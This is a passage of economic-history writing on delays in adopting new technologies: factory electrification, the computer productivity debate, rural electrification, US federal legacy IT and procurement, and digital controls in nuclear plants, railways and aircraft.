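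A rough calculation supports David's emphasis on how factories used their motors. He points out that a cost-saving technology should add most to productivity growth after its share passes 50%, because users switch fastest at that point and each later switch saves a larger proportion of a shrinking total cost. Even if electric drive had halved a factory's costs, the curve in the table would have added about 1.9% a year to productivity in 1909–19 and 2.3% a year in 1919–29, an acceleration far too small to match the actual jump. The jump must also have depended on something that spread later than the motors, such as unit drive and new layouts, or on a cause unrelated to electricity.

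David and Wright identify one such cause in the labour market. More than a million European immigrants arrived each year in the decade before 1914, until the war and then new laws stopped them. After 1920, industrial wages relative to general prices were 50–70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers raised their hiring standards, and workers changed jobs less often. This change was largely independent of electricity, but it coincided with the new factories and probably made them more productive, since an electrified plant depended heavily on reliable workers. The effects of electrification and the labour market change are hard to separate because both reached nearly every industry at once.

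Britain started electrifying its factories later than the United States and had many small local suppliers, but by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Productivity growth in British manufacturing rose from 0.6% a year in 1873–1913 to 1.9% in 1924–37, and capital per unit of output fell in every manufacturing group between 1924 and 1937. David and Wright infer that a follower can adopt a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes.

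The British gain was much smaller. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to education. American firms could recruit high-school graduates, who adapted easily to new routines, while British apprenticeships were in decline and no new form of technical schooling had replaced them. Lost export markets and an overvalued currency must also have held back British industry in the 1920s.

### The dispute over computers

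David meant this history as a guide to computers, but some economists rejected the comparison. Triplett (1998) objected that prices had behaved differently. The price of computing power fell by a factor of more than 2,000 in about 45 years, whereas electricity prices only began to fall in the fourth decade of electric power. Old mills survived because electricity was not cheap enough to make them obsolete, so industry first used it for new purposes, such as powering factories far from a river. Computers, by contrast, quickly displaced mechanical calculators and punched-card sorters. Triplett added that people computerise their most valuable tasks first, so each later use tends to be worth less. If that is right, there is less reason to expect a delayed surge in productivity.

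David replied that the price of useful computing had fallen much more slowly than the price of processing speed, because ever-larger software absorbed the extra power. He cited one estimate that it fell by 7.9% a year in 1987–93. The price of electric power fell by 6.8% a year in the decade after 1902 and by 10% a year in 1912–20. He also calculated that the ratio of secondary motors to all factory drive grew by 26.2% a year in 1899–1914, and the share of computers in equipment services by 26.4% a year in 1979–97. These two rates are less comparable than they look, because David had to extrapolate the computer series from 1992 to 1997 and only the computer figure allows for improvements in quality.

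His better argument is that the speed of change depended mainly on how easily firms could alter everything around the new machine. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003) provide some support for this in *General Purpose Technologies*. They found that information technology was spreading more slowly than electricity had, even though its price was falling at least 100 times faster. This suggests that price alone did not set the pace.

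Another objection is that computers were a lesser invention than electricity. *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (2000), by the economist Robert Gordon, found no acceleration in trend productivity growth in the 88% of the American economy outside durable manufacturing, whereas in the 1920s productivity gains had reached nearly every branch of manufacturing.

David was more cautious about the analogy than many who borrowed it. He used it in 1990 to argue that it was too soon to be disappointed in computers, but he denied that it could predict when, or even whether, a surge in productivity would come. The spread of a technology depends on investments and policy choices that have not yet been made. Electricity took forty years to pay off, but the reasons for that delay are more likely to apply to other technologies than its length is.

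### Public supply and regulation

Some local governments adopted electric light very quickly. Wabash, Indiana, lit its centre with arc lamps in 1880. The English town of Godalming switched its street lighting from gas to electricity in 1881, but went back to gas three years later. Street lighting suited early adoption because a council could replace its lamps without reorganising anything else. Many American towns later built their own power stations, often where private companies saw little profit. By 1907 towns owned about a quarter of the country's central stations, though most were small.

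Regulation developed more slowly. At first, city councils controlled electric companies mainly through franchises, permits to run wires along the streets. Massachusetts put electric companies under a state board in 1887, but most states followed Wisconsin and New York, which gave commissions power over rates and service in 1907, 25 years after Edison opened his Pearl Street station in New York City.

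This delay only partly reflects how long officials took to understand electricity. Companies wanted state regulation too. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main utility, had called for it in 1898, partly as protection from competitors and city ownership. State regulation also suited the technology, because a town council could not easily oversee a network covering many towns. David and Wright argue that escaping municipal control helped utilities finance regional networks. The utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms from about 1914–17, and factories then electrified faster.

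Britain acted later and more directly. Its first public electricity supplies dated from the early 1880s, but Parliament waited more than forty years to deal with the fragmentation of supply. In 1926 it created the Central Electricity Board, which built most of the national grid between 1929 and 1933, less than ten years after the Board was set up.

### Farms and the Rural Electrification Administration

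Nearly 70% of American households had electricity by 1929, but Jovanovic and Rousseau note that rural areas were difficult to reach. According to federal statistics, about 2% of farms had electric service in 1920, 10% in 1930 and 13% in 1935.

The obstacle to electrifying farms was mostly financial. A mile of rural line might serve only three or four farms, and power companies expected each to use little electricity. The companies often asked farmers to pay for much of the line in advance, which few could afford when crop prices were low. Without a line, farmers had no reason to buy the electric pumps and milking machines that would have made the line profitable.

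President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935, and Congress made it permanent the following year. The REA lent the full cost of rural lines at low interest, to be repaid over about 25 years. Officials first expected private power companies to borrow most of the money, but few wanted to build on the agency's terms. Most of it went instead to farmer-owned cooperatives, which repaid the loans from their members' bills. About a third of farms had electricity by 1940 and nearly four-fifths by 1950.

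Public credit let farmers pay for power lines in small monthly installments instead of one large sum in advance. Suppose a farm's share of a line was $300. Few farmers in 1935 had that much to spare, but over 25 years at 3% interest it came to about $1.44 a month. The Rural Electrification Administration (REA) also lent money for the house wiring and appliances that farmers needed to use the power. Its engineers simplified the design of rural lines, which made each mile much cheaper.

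Cooperatives let their members decide where the lines went. A company could serve only the roads with the most promising customers, but a cooperative did not need a profit, and its members wanted a line past every farm in the district. Members recruited their neighbours and often let the line cross their land free of charge. Credit would have achieved much less without the cooperatives, because the existing companies were reluctant to borrow.

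It is uncertain how much of the increase the REA caused. A logistic curve fitted to the shares of farms with electricity in 1920 and 1930, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches roughly 80% by 1950, close to the actual share. This would mean that the agency only made up for the delay caused by the Depression. But the curve assumes that companies would have connected remote farms as readily as those near towns, and the companies' demands for payment in advance suggest otherwise. The timing also suggests that the REA did more, since the share of farms with electricity rose by about 3 percentage points in the five years before 1935 and by about 20 in the five years after, although the economic recovery must have helped. Private companies also connected more farms after 1935, in some cases to keep cooperatives out of their territory.

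Farms passed the halfway mark around 1946, more than 25 years after factories. But once a line arrived, a farmer could have electric light within days, because a farmhouse needed only some wiring and a few lamps. Loans could therefore end the wait much faster for farmers than for manufacturers, who still had to work out how to rebuild their plants even if they had the money.

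## Computers in government offices, 1945–2022

The American government paid for some of the first electronic computers, but by the 2020s several of its most important agencies depended on programs older than most of their staff. The early start is part of the reason. Agencies that computerised in the 1950s and 1960s wrote their own programs, came to depend on them completely, and could never stop work long enough to replace them.

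### The early lead

During the Second World War the US Army commissioned ENIAC, an electronic machine for ballistic calculations. According to the Census Bureau's *UNIVAC I*, the engineer John Mauchly discussed civilian uses with census officials while he was working on ENIAC. In 1946 he and his colleague J. Presper Eckert won a government contract to study a computer for the census. The study was planned for six months but took about a year. They began building the machine, UNIVAC I, in 1948, and the bureau signed a contract for it in March 1951. The first-use lag was about five years from the completion of ENIAC, slightly shorter than the lag for Hollerith's punched cards.

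UNIVAC tabulated part of the 1950 census and all of the 1954 economic census. According to the Census Bureau's *Digital Debut*, the machine ran for 73,000 hours over 12 years, or almost 17 hours a day. *Digital Debut* also calls the bureau the first civilian institution to enter the computer age. If so, it was a few months ahead of the British catering company J. Lyons, which began running routine office work on its own computer in November 1951.

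Social Security, the federal pension programme, had an even larger clerical task. In 1937 it had to issue numbers to 26 million workers, and a French expert advised the government to abandon the idea. The Social Security Administration's *Early Automation Challenges for SSA* describes how IBM developed a new punched-card machine, the collator, for the purpose. The agency began using an electronic calculator in 1950 and received its first large computer, an IBM 705, in August 1955. IBM's technicians took seven months to assemble and test the computer, which then gradually took over most of the programme's accounting.

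The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, followed in the early 1960s, when it moved taxpayers' accounts from local offices to magnetic tape at a new computer centre in Martinsburg, West Virginia. These accounts became the master files, one for individuals and one for businesses. Clerks keyed in the returns, and computers sorted them into the same order as the accounts on the tape. A program then read both together, added each return or payment to the right account, worked out what the taxpayer owed, and wrote a new tape. For decades the IRS did this once a week. The design suited tape very well, because a machine has to read tape from beginning to end, but it worked poorly for answering taxpayers' questions by telephone.

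### How the lead became a trap

Nobody sold ready-made software for taxes or pensions in the 1960s, so government agencies wrote their own, often in assembly language. Each assembly instruction corresponds to a single operation on one family of computers, such as copying a number from one memory location to another. Working at this level helped programmers make good use of slow, expensive machines, but a programmer who reads the code decades later sees thousands of tiny steps with little sign of their purpose.

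Social Security did not have enough written documentation, and at least six organisations had told its managers so since 1971, according to *Solving Social Security's Computer Problems* (1981). The report came from Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which had issued 32 reports on the agency's computing and record-keeping in less than eight years. While GAO's staff were reviewing five major computer projects, Social Security abandoned three and redirected the other two.

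A few years later, Congress got a much better technical account of the problem from its own advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment. *The Social Security Administration and Information Technology* (1986) divided the agency's history into years of "service and satisfaction" up to 1971 and "deepening problems" from 1972. In 1972 Congress had tied pensions to prices and told the agency to take over welfare payments to elderly and disabled people from the states. Several times the agency carried out such laws only through extraordinary efforts that damaged its systems for years. The office also blamed frequent changes of leadership and the lack of a market that would have punished bad decisions quickly. It warned that the IRS and the Census Bureau were vulnerable to the same pressures.

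Social Security's modernisation plan of 1982 was supposed to take five years and cost $500 million. By 1986 the projected cost was nearly $1 billion. The agency had made the most progress in buying hardware, but GAO's *SSA's Modernization Efforts Need Redirection* (1987) found that it had neither modernised its software nor built the integrated database it had promised. The pattern of new hardware running old software has lasted. One of the two Treasury tax systems on GAO's latest list of worrying software is 59 years old and runs on one-year-old hardware.

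Deadlines also made old systems harder to replace. Social Security pays tens of millions of people every month, and the IRS has to be ready for a new filing season every January. Neither agency can close while it installs a new system, so each has to build the new one while the old one is running, then switch over without interrupting payments or tax filing.

Agencies replacing an old system have to copy a program that keeps changing, because much of it is tax or benefit law translated into code. If Congress creates a $1,000 credit that shrinks by 5 cents for every dollar of income above $75,000, programmers can write that in a few lines. A later law raises the threshold for married couples, and another suspends the credit for a single year. The program has to keep all three versions, since people amend old returns. After fifty years, the code may be the only complete record of how the agency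 applies the law. Next year's changes are also due before anyone has finished copying last year's.

Old software can also limit legislators' options. In March 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' systems could not calculate a supplement based on each person's former wages.

Agencies kept these old systems largely because they worked, and the problems appear whenever someone wants to change them. In the same month, Congress told the IRS to send payments to most American households, and the IRS had sent about 160 million by early June, drawing much of the information from its master file. Large banks also computerised early and kept programs from the same decades, so the problems aren't unique to government.

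### Sixty years of the tax master file

The IRS has been trying to replace its master files for most of their existence. Privacy concerns helped to stop one plan in the late 1970s. The next plan, Tax Systems Modernization, cost $2.5 billion between 1986 and 1995, when GAO put it on its high-risk list. The IRS expected to spend more than $8 billion by 2001. GAO's *IRS Management* (1997) described an agency trying to meet the demands of the 1990s with "1950s processes" and 1970s technology. Route Fifty's *IG, GAO again assail IRS on modernization* (2000) reported that the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration put the cost of a decade of failed modernisation at more than $3 billion.

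The IRS then tried to move taxpayer records to a new database in stages, starting with the simplest returns. It expected this system, the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), to cost $66 million and be ready by late 2001. It stopped developing CADE in 2009 after spending about $400 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Business Systems Modernization Program* (2024). CADE processed about 40 million returns that year, but the IRS now had two systems to update whenever tax law changed, and the harder returns were still in the old one.

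The second phase of its successor, CADE 2, was due to be completed in January 2014. That date moved to 2023, and by 2024 the IRS expected full deployment between 2028 and 2030. Some of the delay had little to do with programming. In 2022 the IRS suspended two projects essential to replacing the individual master file because it needed money and staff to deal with a backlog of paper returns from the pandemic. GAO's *IRS Needs to Complete Modernization Plans and Fully Address Cloud Computing Requirements* (2023) noted that the suspension left the replacement with no target date. Funding was also erratic. The Congressional Research Service reports that annual appropriations for modernisation peaked at $406 million in 2002, fell to $110 million in 2018 and reached zero in 2023, when the agency had other money from the Inflation Reduction Act.

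The hardest part of CADE 2 was a project, begun in 2016, to translate the two most complex programs in the master file from assembly language into Java, a modern programming language. The new programs had to produce the same outputs as the old ones. According to TIGTA's *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), testers ran the same data through both versions and compared the results. A mismatch could be an error in the Java, an inconsistency in the old data, or a harmless difference. Speed was also a problem, as one job with a three-hour limit took 4.6 hours until the team increased the number of mainframe partitions from two to four.

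The IRS had planned to complete 38 processing cycles without a defect before it ran the two systems side by side. The team could not fix the defects in time, so the chief information officer agreed to start the parallel run in April 2024 and repair the code during it. Because the run would miss the peak of the filing season, the new programs would face their first peak in early 2025, when real refunds depended on them. TIGTA reported the IRS's estimate that a six-month delay might cost as much as $70 million. In September 2024 the IRS accepted a delay and kept the old programs for one more season, according to Nextgov's *IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season* (2024). That was probably the right choice, given the risks TIGTA listed.

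The new engine went into production in 2025, and two of its critical runs have worked consistently since the middle of that year, according to the IRS's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*. The agency also put into production Java versions of several programs that prepare transactions for posting, and used AI tools to improve some of that code. It had not yet begun work on the programs that finalise accounts or on the new store for the accounts. The master file was therefore still in use in 2026, more than sixty years after the first tapes and forty years after Tax Systems Modernization began.

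Politics interrupted the work again in 2025. The IRS had spent about $2 billion on 23 modernisation programmes in the 2024 fiscal year, and most were on track, according to FedScoop. MeriTalk reported that the agency paused all 23 in early 2025 to reconsider its priorities. GAO counted seven different commissioners that year by August.

### The age and cost of old systems

The latest government-wide figures come from GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems* (2025). GAO asked 24 agencies to nominate the systems most in need of replacement, scored 69 of them on factors such as age, cost and security, and selected the worst 11. These were between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. Eight used outdated programming languages, and seven had known security weaknesses that the agencies could not fix without replacing or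 modernising the system.

Agencies do replace old systems, but slowly. By February 2025 they had modernised three of the ten worst systems on GAO's 2019 list, and 28 of the 65 that agencies had nominated that year. The Department of Health and Human Services is not due to finish modernising one of the ten until 2035.

GAO also reports that agencies planned to spend $83 billion, or 79% of their 2025 technology budgets, on operations and maintenance. This figure includes the cost of running new systems, although people often quote it as the cost of old ones. GAO says nobody knows how much goes to old systems. The 11 worst systems account for less than 1% of the total.

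### Three large failures

Agencies have also failed at projects with less old code or none. GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) repeats auditors' decades-old complaint that federal projects too often fail or run late and over budget. Three of the best-known cases, two American and one English, had different causes.

In the early 1980s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out to replace the computers, software and screens that air traffic controllers used. In 1983 it expected the new system, called the Advanced Automation System, to cost $2.5 billion and be finished by 1996. It chose IBM as the main contractor in 1988. By 1994 the expected cost had risen to about $7.6 billion and some parts were up to eight years behind schedule, and the FAA cancelled or cut back most of the programme. About $1.5 billion of the $2.6 billion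 it had spent produced nothing usable.

The FAA had asked for too much and kept changing its requirements. It wanted the system's most critical functions to be unavailable for no more than three seconds a year, which forced IBM to write very elaborate software to recover from faults. Controllers tracked each flight on a strip of paper, and the FAA and IBM spent years arguing over how an electronic strip should behave. The FAA then bought only new screens and workstations, kept the existing flight software, and had the new equipment in all its long-distance control centres by 2000. The agency still replaces its systems slowly, and GAO reported in 2024 that its air traffic investments took more than 12 years on average to complete once planned.

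England's National Programme for IT began in 2002 as a ten-year effort to connect the whole National Health Service. Its main part was an electronic health record for every patient. In 2006 the National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, estimated the total cost at £12.4 billion. Officials in London divided the country into five regions and signed a contract for each within about a year, before most hospital doctors had much say in what they would get. One of the four regional suppliers withdrew in 2006, and the health service ended another's contract in 2008. Ministers announced in 2011 that they would dismantle the programme, and by 2013 the estimated cost was £9.8 billion.

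Parts of the programme worked well, including a national network and digital X-ray systems, which did much the same job in every hospital. The patient record systems did not work well, because hospitals already had different systems and different ways of admitting, treating and discharging people, so a single product for each region suited few of them. The auditors concluded in 2011 that the £2.7 billion spent on detailed care records had not been value for money.

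HealthCare.gov, the website where Americans buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, opened on 1 October 2013 and failed within hours. About 250,000 people tried to use it at once, several times as many as its managers had planned for, and only six enrolled on the first day. The main contract had grown from $56 million to more than $200 million, and by March 2014 the government had committed about $840 million to the site and its supporting systems.

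The agency in charge had made policy decisions late, which left little time for testing, and had hired dozens of contractors without making anyone responsible for the whole site. The repair began with management changes. The White House brought in an experienced executive, Jeffrey Zients, and engineers from technology companies, and one contractor took charge of coordinating the rest. The team installed monitoring tools to see which parts were failing, met daily, and fixed the most important faults first. By 1 December it had made more than 400 fixes, and the site could handle 50,000 users at a time. By the following April, about 5.4 million people had chosen a plan through it.

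The repair took two months because most of the design was sound enough to keep, and because a president's reputation depended on it. More engineers and a daily meeting would not have rescued the English programme, because it had bought systems that many hospitals did not want. These projects are not typical. They are famous because they were so large, and large projects fail more often than small ones, in private companies as well as in government.

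### The path of a federal purchase

A federal agency has to go through several stages before it can use a new system. The durations below are rough figures for a large purchase under the rules in force around 2022.

| Step | Typical time | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Budget request and appropriation | 18–24 months | Spending that Congress has not approved |
| Tender | 6–18 months | Favouritism and high prices |
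| Protest by a losing bidder | Up to 100 days at GAO | Unfair or unlawful awards |
| Security authorisation | 6–18 months | Theft of data and sabotage |
| Data access | 1–12 months | Misuse of personal records |
| Training | Weeks to months | Mistakes by staff |

Agencies start work on a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins on 1 October. A modernisation request from the IRS, for instance, goes through TIGTA, GAO and the White House budget office before the appropriations committees see it. Congress has passed all its regular spending bills on time for only four fiscal years since the mid-1970s. When the bills are late, stopgap laws generally let agencies continue existing work but not start anything new, which can delay replacing an old system. Many appropriations also expire after a year, but software projects take longer.

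In a tender, the agency publishes its requirements, companies bid, and officials score the bids. A losing company can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has 100 days to decide. In most cases the winner has to stop work until the protest is resolved. This gives the existing supplier a reason to protest even with a weak case, since the agency may keep paying it during the dispute. But many protests have merit. In the 2022 fiscal year GAO upheld only 13% of those it decided, yet about half of all protesters got some correction, usually because the agency acted before GAO ruled.

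Before a US federal computer system goes live, a senior official must sign an authorisation accepting its security risks. Cloud services, which run on a supplier's computers, have gone through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) since 2011. At the most common security level, the supplier documents how it meets about 325 requirements, from encryption to background checks on staff. An independent assessor tests the service against them, and an agency reviews the results. Other agencies can then reuse the file, which saves them most of the work. The first authorisation often took a year or more and could cost the supplier over $1 million, so many small companies never applied.

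Privacy law sets the rules on data. An agency that sets up a new collection of personal records generally has to publish a notice and allow 30 days for comment. Two agencies that want to match their records to decide who gets benefits have to negotiate a written agreement. Tax records have stricter protection.

Suppose an agency decides in April of year one that it needs cloud software to handle claims. The money arrives 18 months later, in October of year two, if Congress passes the budget on time. A one-year tender ends in October of year three. An unsuccessful bid protest delays the start until January of year four, and security authorisation takes until January of year five. After six months of data agreements and training, staff begin using the software in July of year five, more than four years after the decision, even though no step took unusually long. An agency can cut the time by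 more than half if it already has money, buys through an existing contract and chooses a service that another agency has authorised.

Some of these steps prevent harm. In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, reported that 11 of the agency's 47 major systems had no valid security authorisation. In 2015 the agency disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. The tests required for authorisation might have exposed weaknesses that the agency could fix, though the authorisation itself would not have stopped the intruders. An official authorised HealthCare.gov four days before it opened, when engineers had not finished the security tests. Privacy agreements and competitive tenders also address real abuses, even if the paperwork takes longer than it should.

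The case for the annual budget process is weaker. Congress has to control spending, but it could do so with multi-year funding, as the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official who represents taxpayers within the IRS, has proposed. Extra layers of review have a poor record of catching problems, as Social Security's 32 audit reports suggest. In 2017 Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends or grants money outside the annual cycle. By April 2025 it had approved 69 projects worth more than $1 billion. The first 24 projects that GAO examined were expected to save about $756 million, but had saved only $14.8 million by late 2023.

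### Electronic tax filing

While the IRS was struggling with the master file, it succeeded in moving individual returns to electronic filing. In 1986, five tax preparers in Cincinnati, Phoenix and the Raleigh-Durham area sent in about 25,000 returns over telephone lines. The service covered the whole country by 1990, when about 4.2 million people used it. The share of individual returns filed electronically passed 10% around 1993 and 90% around 2019. That spread time of roughly 25 years is slightly shorter than the one for electric motors in American factories. For the 2026 season, the share was 99%, according to interim TIGTA results reported by FedScoop.

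Electronic filing immediately benefited both taxpayers and the IRS. Taxpayers got their refunds weeks earlier, and the IRS no longer had to type in their returns or correct so many errors, because tax software checked the arithmetic before sending them. Private companies wrote the software and paid to advertise it. In the early years, preparers had another reason to file electronically, because they could earn fees by arranging loans against the coming refund. When the IRS tightened its fraud checks in 1995, which made those loans riskier, the number of electronic returns fell from about 13.5 million to 11.8 million.

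The IRS could also expand electronic filing gradually. It began with a few preparers and simple returns, and filers who had trouble could still mail a paper form, so a fault in the new system could not stop tax collection. Congress set a target of 80% of returns filed electronically by 2007, which the IRS reached about five years late. The IRS removed one obstacle by letting people sign with a PIN they chose instead of mailing a signed form. A 2009 law then required most paid preparers to file electronically, when the majority already did.

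Relying on private companies had drawbacks. In 2002 the IRS agreed not to offer its own online filing service, and in return software companies promised most taxpayers free versions of their products. Only a few percent of those eligible used them in a typical year, and some companies steered customers towards paid products.

Electronic filing did not require a new master file. The IRS converted electronic returns into the format its old programs used, and those programs processed them like returns typed in by clerks. Keeping the old system made the change safe and cheap, much as the Civil Service had taken on typists without a new filing system. It also meant that the IRS updated most accounts only once a week until 2012, even though taxpayers could send a return in seconds.

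## Digital technology in hospitals, railways, aircraft, power plants and banks before 2022

Critical industries bought computers for their paperwork about as early as governments did, but most took much longer to rely on them to run reactors and trains or keep patient records. American railroads, power companies and banks are mostly private, so they could buy equipment without the annual budgets and tenders that slow federal agencies. They still waited because regulators had to approve safety equipment, rival owners had to agree on compatible systems, expensive machines lasted for decades, and old software was risky to replace. In health care, two changes in what the government would pay for each ended a long delay, one within a few years and the other within a few weeks.

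### Certification: digital controls in nuclear plants

A reactor protection system monitors the core and shuts the reactor down if a reading passes a safe limit. American plants built in the 1970s did this with analogue electronics, which compare electrical signals using fixed circuits instead of software. Canadian reactors had used digital controls since about 1970, and Britain, France and Japan had them in their newest plants by the mid-1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997). American owners had gone digital mainly in equipment not essential to safety.

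The owner of a US nuclear plant could change equipment without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, if the change raised no new safety question. Digital safety equipment often did raise one, and the owner then had to apply to amend the plant's licence. Some utilities told the National Research Council that they budgeted six months to a year and up to several million dollars for the review of a major change, but the Commission's staff disputed those figures. Two of the Commission's advisory committees worried that its staff understood digital controls less well than the industry did.

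The Commission worried most that one software fault could disable every copy of a system at once. At the Oconee plant in South Carolina, the new protection system has four separate channels and shuts the reactor down when any two detect a problem. If each channel fails independently once in 1,000 emergencies, the system fails only when at least three channels fail together, which happens about four times in a billion. But if all four run the same program, and a bug disables that program once in 100,000 emergencies, the risk is about 2,500 times higher, and extra channels don't reduce it. Testing can't easily rule out such a rare bug, because it would take about 300,000 realistic trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 100,000.

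British and Finnish regulators shared the American regulators' concern. Britain required a hardwired backup at its Sizewell B plant, and Finland required one at Olkiluoto 3, according to Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine.

Oconee's owner, Duke Energy, was a willing adopter. Faults in its analogue controls had shut reactors down in the 1990s, and in 1998 it began to install digital versions of controls that were not safety systems. The protection system took much longer:

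| Date | Step at Oconee |
|---|---|
| May 2000 | The Commission approves the supplier's digital platform for use in American plants |
| 2003 | Duke approves the project internally |
| 2006 | Duke applies, then withdraws because the design is unfinished |
| January 2008 | Duke applies again |
| January 2010 | The Commission approves the upgrade |
| 2011–2013 | Planned installation during refuelling stops |

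The final review involved 142 document submissions, 16 supplements to the application and four audits, two of them at a test site in Germany. Nuclear Engineering International places most of the blame on Duke and its supplier, Areva, for departing from long-established guidance without giving the Commission enough information to judge their alternatives. For instance, Areva had hoped to rely on a simulation tool that the Commission had never reviewed. The slow pace also created more work, because Areva had changed the platform since its approval in 2000 and had to document the changes.

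The successful application took only two years, so the review explains a small part of the delay. The expected cost and uncertainty of a review probably mattered more, because they discouraged owners from applying while their analogue equipment still worked. An operator quoted in Reuters Events' *US operator urges faster changes to I&C rules holding back digitization* complained that the rules made owners assume a shared software failure would happen unless they could prove otherwise. The comparison with other countries makes American regulators look slower than they were, because the United States had almost stopped building reactors and had to fit digital controls into old ones. France introduced digital controls gradually with each new generation of reactors.

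By January 2026, few plants had converted to digital controls as fully as Oconee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Approves Major Digital Upgrade for Commercial Reactor Safety System Controls* (2026) described much of the American fleet as still dependent on analogue controls. The Commission had just allowed the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one, the first such approval for an operating plant. Constellation (2026), the owner, put the project's cost at $167 million.

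### Coordination: positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train automatically if the driver is about to hit another train, take a curve too fast, enter a work zone or run through a switch set the wrong way. Equipment along the track sends a computer on the locomotive speed limits and permission to proceed. The computer calculates the braking distance and brakes if the driver doesn't. Simpler devices are much older. In 1922 federal regulators ordered 49 American railroads to install automatic train stops or speed controls on some lines, and Germany, Britain and France have had some form of automatic train control since the 1930s, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Status of Positive Train Control Implementation* (2015).

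The usual figure for the American delay in adopting positive train control (PTC) is 50 years. In 1969 two commuter trains collided at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people, and in 1970 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, issued its first recommendation on automatic train control. Schanoes, a retired railroad manager, objects in *PTC's 50th Anniversary?* that the NTSB had asked only for a study of whether some form of automatic control was feasible where passenger trains meet. Schanoes adds that satellite positioning, which the big freight railroads' version of PTC relies on, was not readily available to civilians until the 1990s. The objection is sound, and 1990 is a fairer starting point, though it still gives a delay of 30 years. That year the NTSB put train control on its list of most wanted safety improvements, and railroads had by then developed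 two radio-based systems, which they later abandoned.

Cost explains much of the railroads' delay in installing positive train control (PTC), and by an ordinary cost-benefit test they had good reason to wait. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* reports federal estimates from 2009 that the system would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain. Maintenance alone would cost over nine times the expected safety benefits of $90 million a year. Most people who die on American railroads are trespassers or are hit at level crossings, and PTC protects neither group. Officials hoped for much larger savings from better scheduling, but those depended on a more advanced system than the one railroads eventually chose.

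Shared track made the problem harder, because passenger trains often run on lines that freight companies own, and freight companies run trains on each other's lines. A commuter railroad that equipped its own trains would still be at risk from a freight driver who missed a signal, and it couldn't install trackside equipment on a line it did not own. The Federal Railroad Administration said in 1998 that passenger railroads could not make such lines much safer unless freight companies invested too. Each company would have paid largely to protect other companies' passengers and crews.

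Congress made positive train control (PTC) mandatory after another disaster. On 12 September 2008 a commuter train driver in Chatsworth, Los Angeles, missed a red signal while texting and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people. Less than five weeks later the president signed a law requiring PTC by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or the most dangerous chemicals. Congress was already considering bills to require it, but the crash sped them up.

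Most railroads missed the deadline. The regulator issued the final technical rules in January 2010, 15 months into the seven-year period. There were only four major suppliers. Railroads also needed radio frequencies, which some licence holders refused to sell and others offered only on terms the railroads thought unfair. By August 2015 the Federal Railroad Administration had received three of the 38 safety plans it needed. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) found that 20 of 29 railroads expected to finish between one and five years late. That October Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed all their equipment by then.

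Installing the equipment was easier than making the systems work together. When a train crosses onto another company's track, its computer needs that company's speed limits and signals immediately. Each pair of companies had to agree on terms, equip the visiting locomotives, and test the connection first in a laboratory and then on the line. One large freight railroad had 260 "tenants", companies that run trains on its track, to consider. Fleming (2019), in *Positive Train Control*, told the Senate that by March 2019 railroads had installed nearly all the equipment but had completed only 38 of the 227 pairings required, or 17%. A railroad's safety plan could run to 5,000 pages.

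On 29 December 2020, days before the deadline, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced that positive train control was operating on all 57,536 required route miles, 12 years after the law passed. The total cost was about $14 billion by federal estimates, and the government had supplied about $3.4 billion in grants and loans. The law was probably decisive, since the railroads had experimented with such systems for 25 years without agreeing to install one nationally.

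NTSB (2021) counted 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that positive train control (PTC) could have prevented. These accidents killed 305 people, but many happened before a workable system existed, so the total overstates the deaths caused by the delay. The NTSB's count of 22 preventable accidents between the 2008 law and September 2018 is a better measure of the harm from the missed deadlines. One was a derailment in Washington State that killed three people on a line where PTC was installed but not yet switched on. According to Trains, a railroad magazine, main-line collisions fell by 91% between 1975 and 2018, before PTC was complete. As with steamboat boilers, most of the improvement came before the regulation took full effect.

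Europe's experience also suggests that divided ownership was a major cause of the delay. European railways had automatic train control within their own networks decades before the American mandate, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they have struggled for decades to make their systems work together across borders.

### Long-lived equipment: fly-by-wire

In a conventional airliner, the pilot's controls move cables that operate hydraulic valves, and these move the surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which decide how far each surface should move and can block commands that would stall or overstress the aircraft. NASA tested a digital version on a converted F-8 fighter from 1972, at first with a computer from the Apollo moon programme, and made 210 flights over 13 years. The first airliner with digital fly-by-wire,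 the Airbus A320, flew in 1987 and entered service in 1988, about 16 years after NASA's first test flight. Boeing's first, the 777, entered service in 1995.

Airbus faced the same risk of a shared software fault that worried nuclear regulators. It gave the A320 two types of flight control computer, from different manufacturers and with separately written programs, and kept a basic mechanical backup. Aviation authorities certified the aircraft in 1988, when owners of American nuclear plants had barely begun to consider digital protection. Airbus had the big advantage of spreading the cost of certification over about 10,000 A320-family aircraft by 2022, compared with three reactors at the Oconee nuclear plant.

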